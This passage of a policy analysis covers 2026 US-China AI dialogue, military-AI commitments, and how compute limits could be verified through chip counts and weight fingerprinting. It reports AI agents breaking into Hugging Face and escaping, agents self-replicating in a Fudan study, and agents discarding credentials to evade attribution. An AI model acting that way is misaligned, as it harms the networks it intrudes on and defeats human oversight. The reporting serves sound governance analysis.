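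The two countries first held the AI dialogue in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place under their mechanism for trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior backing, but a tariff dispute could easily interrupt it.

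Both governments published statements on 26 September. They agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents, hold another AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. In an answer published in Sina's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term, and it kept using "artificial intelligence". The disagreement matters little because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But because he does, an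 American promise about "super intelligence" may have nothing to do with machines far more capable than people.

The governments also disagree about how large a role the dialogue should play. When asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration wants no international regulator.

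Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", a danger similar to the one Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had described in May.

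The incident channel still lacks basic rules. Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Even clear rules would not have produced a timely warning in July, because OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. The speed of a hotline between governments depends on how quickly companies notice and report incidents.

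### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

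The most specific result is an American claim about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the evidence for the agreement is one official's summary.

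Bessent's two sentences also describe different rules. If people must take part in any military decision, neither country could let a missile-defence system fire automatically, so both would probably reject that rule. If the rule covers only major actions, it would allow automatic defence and drones that pick their own targets, and somebody would have to define "major". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Satellite photographs of a damaged airfield, for example, wouldn't show whether an officer approved the strike.

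On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

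This was still a change for a president who had dismissed the case for slowing down as a conspiracy. Domestic pressure may help explain the change, since he had recently replaced the White House cyber director over technology outages. But in Shenzhen he also promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026)). The two positions are compatible if he wants a private understanding with Xi and no international rules. They leave little room for a slowdown that limits American companies by law.

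United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. No official account of that meeting has come to light. By then the dispute over technology had worsened again. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said that American limits on chips and remote computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Beijing had just imposed export controls on advanced robots, and the Trump administration had announced plans for new tariffs. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that the presidents expect to meet in Miami before then.

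In two and a half years, the two governments have made several statements about human control and agreed to create one channel, but they have not explained how it will work. They have published no limits on AI training, capabilities or release.

### Why pacing looks like containment from Beijing

Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay and, according to The Korea Times, accused him of fearmongering about China. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to be suspicious of his plan, because he wants an agreement with China only after the United States has tightened its chip controls and widened its lead. They could see this as an offer to stop the race once China can no longer win it.

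The United States strengthened that impression on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The companies had been renting these chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train models, and Beijing called the rule "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Mint reports that the Treasury, which Bessent heads, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent therefore leads the safety talks while helping to restrict China's computing power.

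If the United States and China slowed their frontier AI research equally, the gap between them would grow in calendar time. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries slow to 70% of normal speed. Chinese laboratories would then need ten months to reach today's American level (7 ÷ 0.7), which gives Beijing reason to dislike an equal slowdown. Washington has reason to dislike an agreement that neither country go beyond a fixed level of ability, because China would eventually reach that level and the American lead would disappear.

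Nuclear history suggests that a country behind in an arms race seldom wants to freeze it. The Soviet Union accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972, after overtaking the United States in the number of land-based ones. China has long refused to join American and Russian nuclear reductions on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller.

Bessent argues that American laboratories need their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, says that tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The Cold War partly supports him, because Western governments embargoed sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the missile negotiations. But the Soviet Union could build missiles without Western parts, whereas Chinese laboratories want the chips that Washington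 withholds.

McGuire's own goals also show what worries Beijing. He wants the dialogue to produce safety agreements that would probably hold back Chinese AI development somewhat and limit American capabilities only modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander think that chip controls should stay out of the safety talks and that the United States should not use those talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

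China's complaint is also self-interested, since China would benefit from looser controls whether or not it slowed down. There is no known public Chinese offer to slow down in exchange for more chips. Anger at how Amodei described China does not show that Beijing would reject a slowdown on terms it considered fair.

### What China proposes instead

China prefers to discuss AI in bodies where most countries have a vote. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its home. In November Xi promoted the idea at a regional summit in South Korea, saying the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump had already left South Korea, and his administration has rejected attempts to regulate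 AI through international bodies.

The proposal would serve Chinese interests even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. China could offer its open models to countries that cannot afford American ones, and an organisation in Shanghai would give it influence over technical standards. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI in the same week that the bilateral dialogue began. Poorer countries can reasonably want AI to be shared widely, but sharing it would not by itself slow frontier development.

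The United States has been forming its own international groups on AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, did not include China. Two years later, the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, asked about the declaration on 16 November, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive circles.

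China has sometimes been more willing than the United States to sign general statements on AI. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI while the United States and Britain declined. Neither text limited what a laboratory could build, so signing committed China to very little.

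### Scientists and think tanks

Scientists have agreed on more specific limits than their governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a list of red lines for AI. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other red lines prohibit AI systems from seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving their developers.

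Nine months later, agents copied themselves when the Fudan University researchers instructed them to. It is debatable whether the agents crossed the line, since they were following instructions. But no institution was responsible for deciding, and the developers faced no consequences.

Scientists' meetings helped during the Cold War mainly by preparing ideas that governments took up later. The Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together from 1957, discussed how to detect nuclear tests years before the partial test ban of 1963. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held similar discussions about AI and security since 2019. Such meetings can establish which AI tests both sides trust, but their participants cannot grant access to a company's models. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Amodei refused when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos.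 They think even access for defensive purposes is now politically impossible in Washington.

### What could inspectors check today?

Data centres for the largest models are hard to hide. They need large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which satellites can photograph, and only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. The number of chips needed for a training run is

$$N=\frac{C}{r\,t}$$

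where *C* is the total number of calculations, *r* is how many of them one chip completes per second and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. The table assumes a run of one year on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Each chip does about 400 trillion useful calculations a second and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Calculations in the training run | Chips needed for a year | Electric power |
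|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 110 megawatts |
| 10²⁸ | 790,000 | 1,100 megawatts |

A training run of 10²⁸ calculations would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and foreign intelligence would almost certainly notice the site. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law starts to apply above 10²⁶. Runs of those sizes would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, so a treaty that used these thresholds would be much harder to verify than one that covered only the largest projects.

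Seeing a data centre does not tell an inspector what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is holding.
2. The developer keeps a record of the code and data for every large training run.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
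4. The developer shows which run each fingerprint came from, and the inspectors repeat a small part of that run to see if the results match.

Inspectors would not need to check many chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 8,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors checked 375 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 8,000 (1 − 0.992³⁷⁵).

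The calculation assumes that the country has declared all its chips and that nobody has tampered with the records. Today's chips have no recording system that both governments trust, and building one would be politically as well as technically difficult. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American legislators had proposed tracking the location of exported chips. American officials cannot say where all the smuggled chips went. For a full count, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories that make chips for Huawei.

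Hidden projects are a harder problem because a government could keep chips out of official records, spread them over several sites and accept slower training. Intelligence agencies might learn of such a project from intercepted messages or an informant, but the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a defector described it.

Nobody has a good way to verify progress in software. Researchers carry ideas for better algorithms in their heads and can test many of them on small models. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a forbidden model that needs 79,000 chips today would need only about 8,000 in about 27 months. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have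 to look for ever smaller sites.

A limit on initial training runs would leave another gap, because a company can greatly improve a model afterwards by letting it practise tasks. The computers doing this may look much like computers serving customers.

With existing methods, the two countries could probably verify a temporary halt to very large new data centres, and perhaps to the largest training runs if they allowed inspectors inside. They could not verify a promise to stop research on better algorithms. Pacing as Amodei describes it would need a level of verification between these two, with outsiders inside the laboratories. American companies have so far given evaluators less access than that.

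### Exchanging methods or accepting limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. The experts would also share ways to keep models doing what users intend. The dialogue would involve no negotiation. Each country would decide for itself what to do with the information, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action.

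The two countries could start exchanging testing methods at once, since this requires no inspectors and neither side would have to trust the other's promises. The exchange might also change a government's mind, because a Chinese official is more likely to believe a warning about rogue agents after Chinese engineers have repeated the test on Chinese models. But governments caught in a trust dilemma need evidence that the other side is holding back, and exchanging testing methods provides very little.

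Others want the two governments to go further. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests that they define red lines for AI in cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both governments already regulate developers, so agreeing on common duties would be a smaller step than a joint slowdown. Those duties would not cover models that companies or armies use only internally.

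MacCarthy and Schonander consider red lines and release restrictions premature until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Their caution fits the Cold War record, in which 24 years passed between the hotline and the missile treaty that put inspectors at the factory gate. Amodei, however, fears that far more dangerous agents could arrive within a year, and if they do, a dialogue that builds trust slowly may not produce a limit in time. If he is wrong, demanding a binding treaty now could end the only talks the two governments have.

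The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a model for a middle course that would not require access to laboratories. Each government could promise to keep its companies' agents out of the other's critical networks, report any that escaped and meet regularly to examine complaints. The victim of an intrusion can often detect it without inspecting the other country's data centres. Identifying the source is harder than at sea, where warships fly flags. When Hugging Face disclosed that agents had broken in, it did not know whose they were. China's latest safety framework advises operators to give every agent its own identity. A shared version of that rule would help investigators trace an agent that still carried its credentials, but not one that had learned to discard them.
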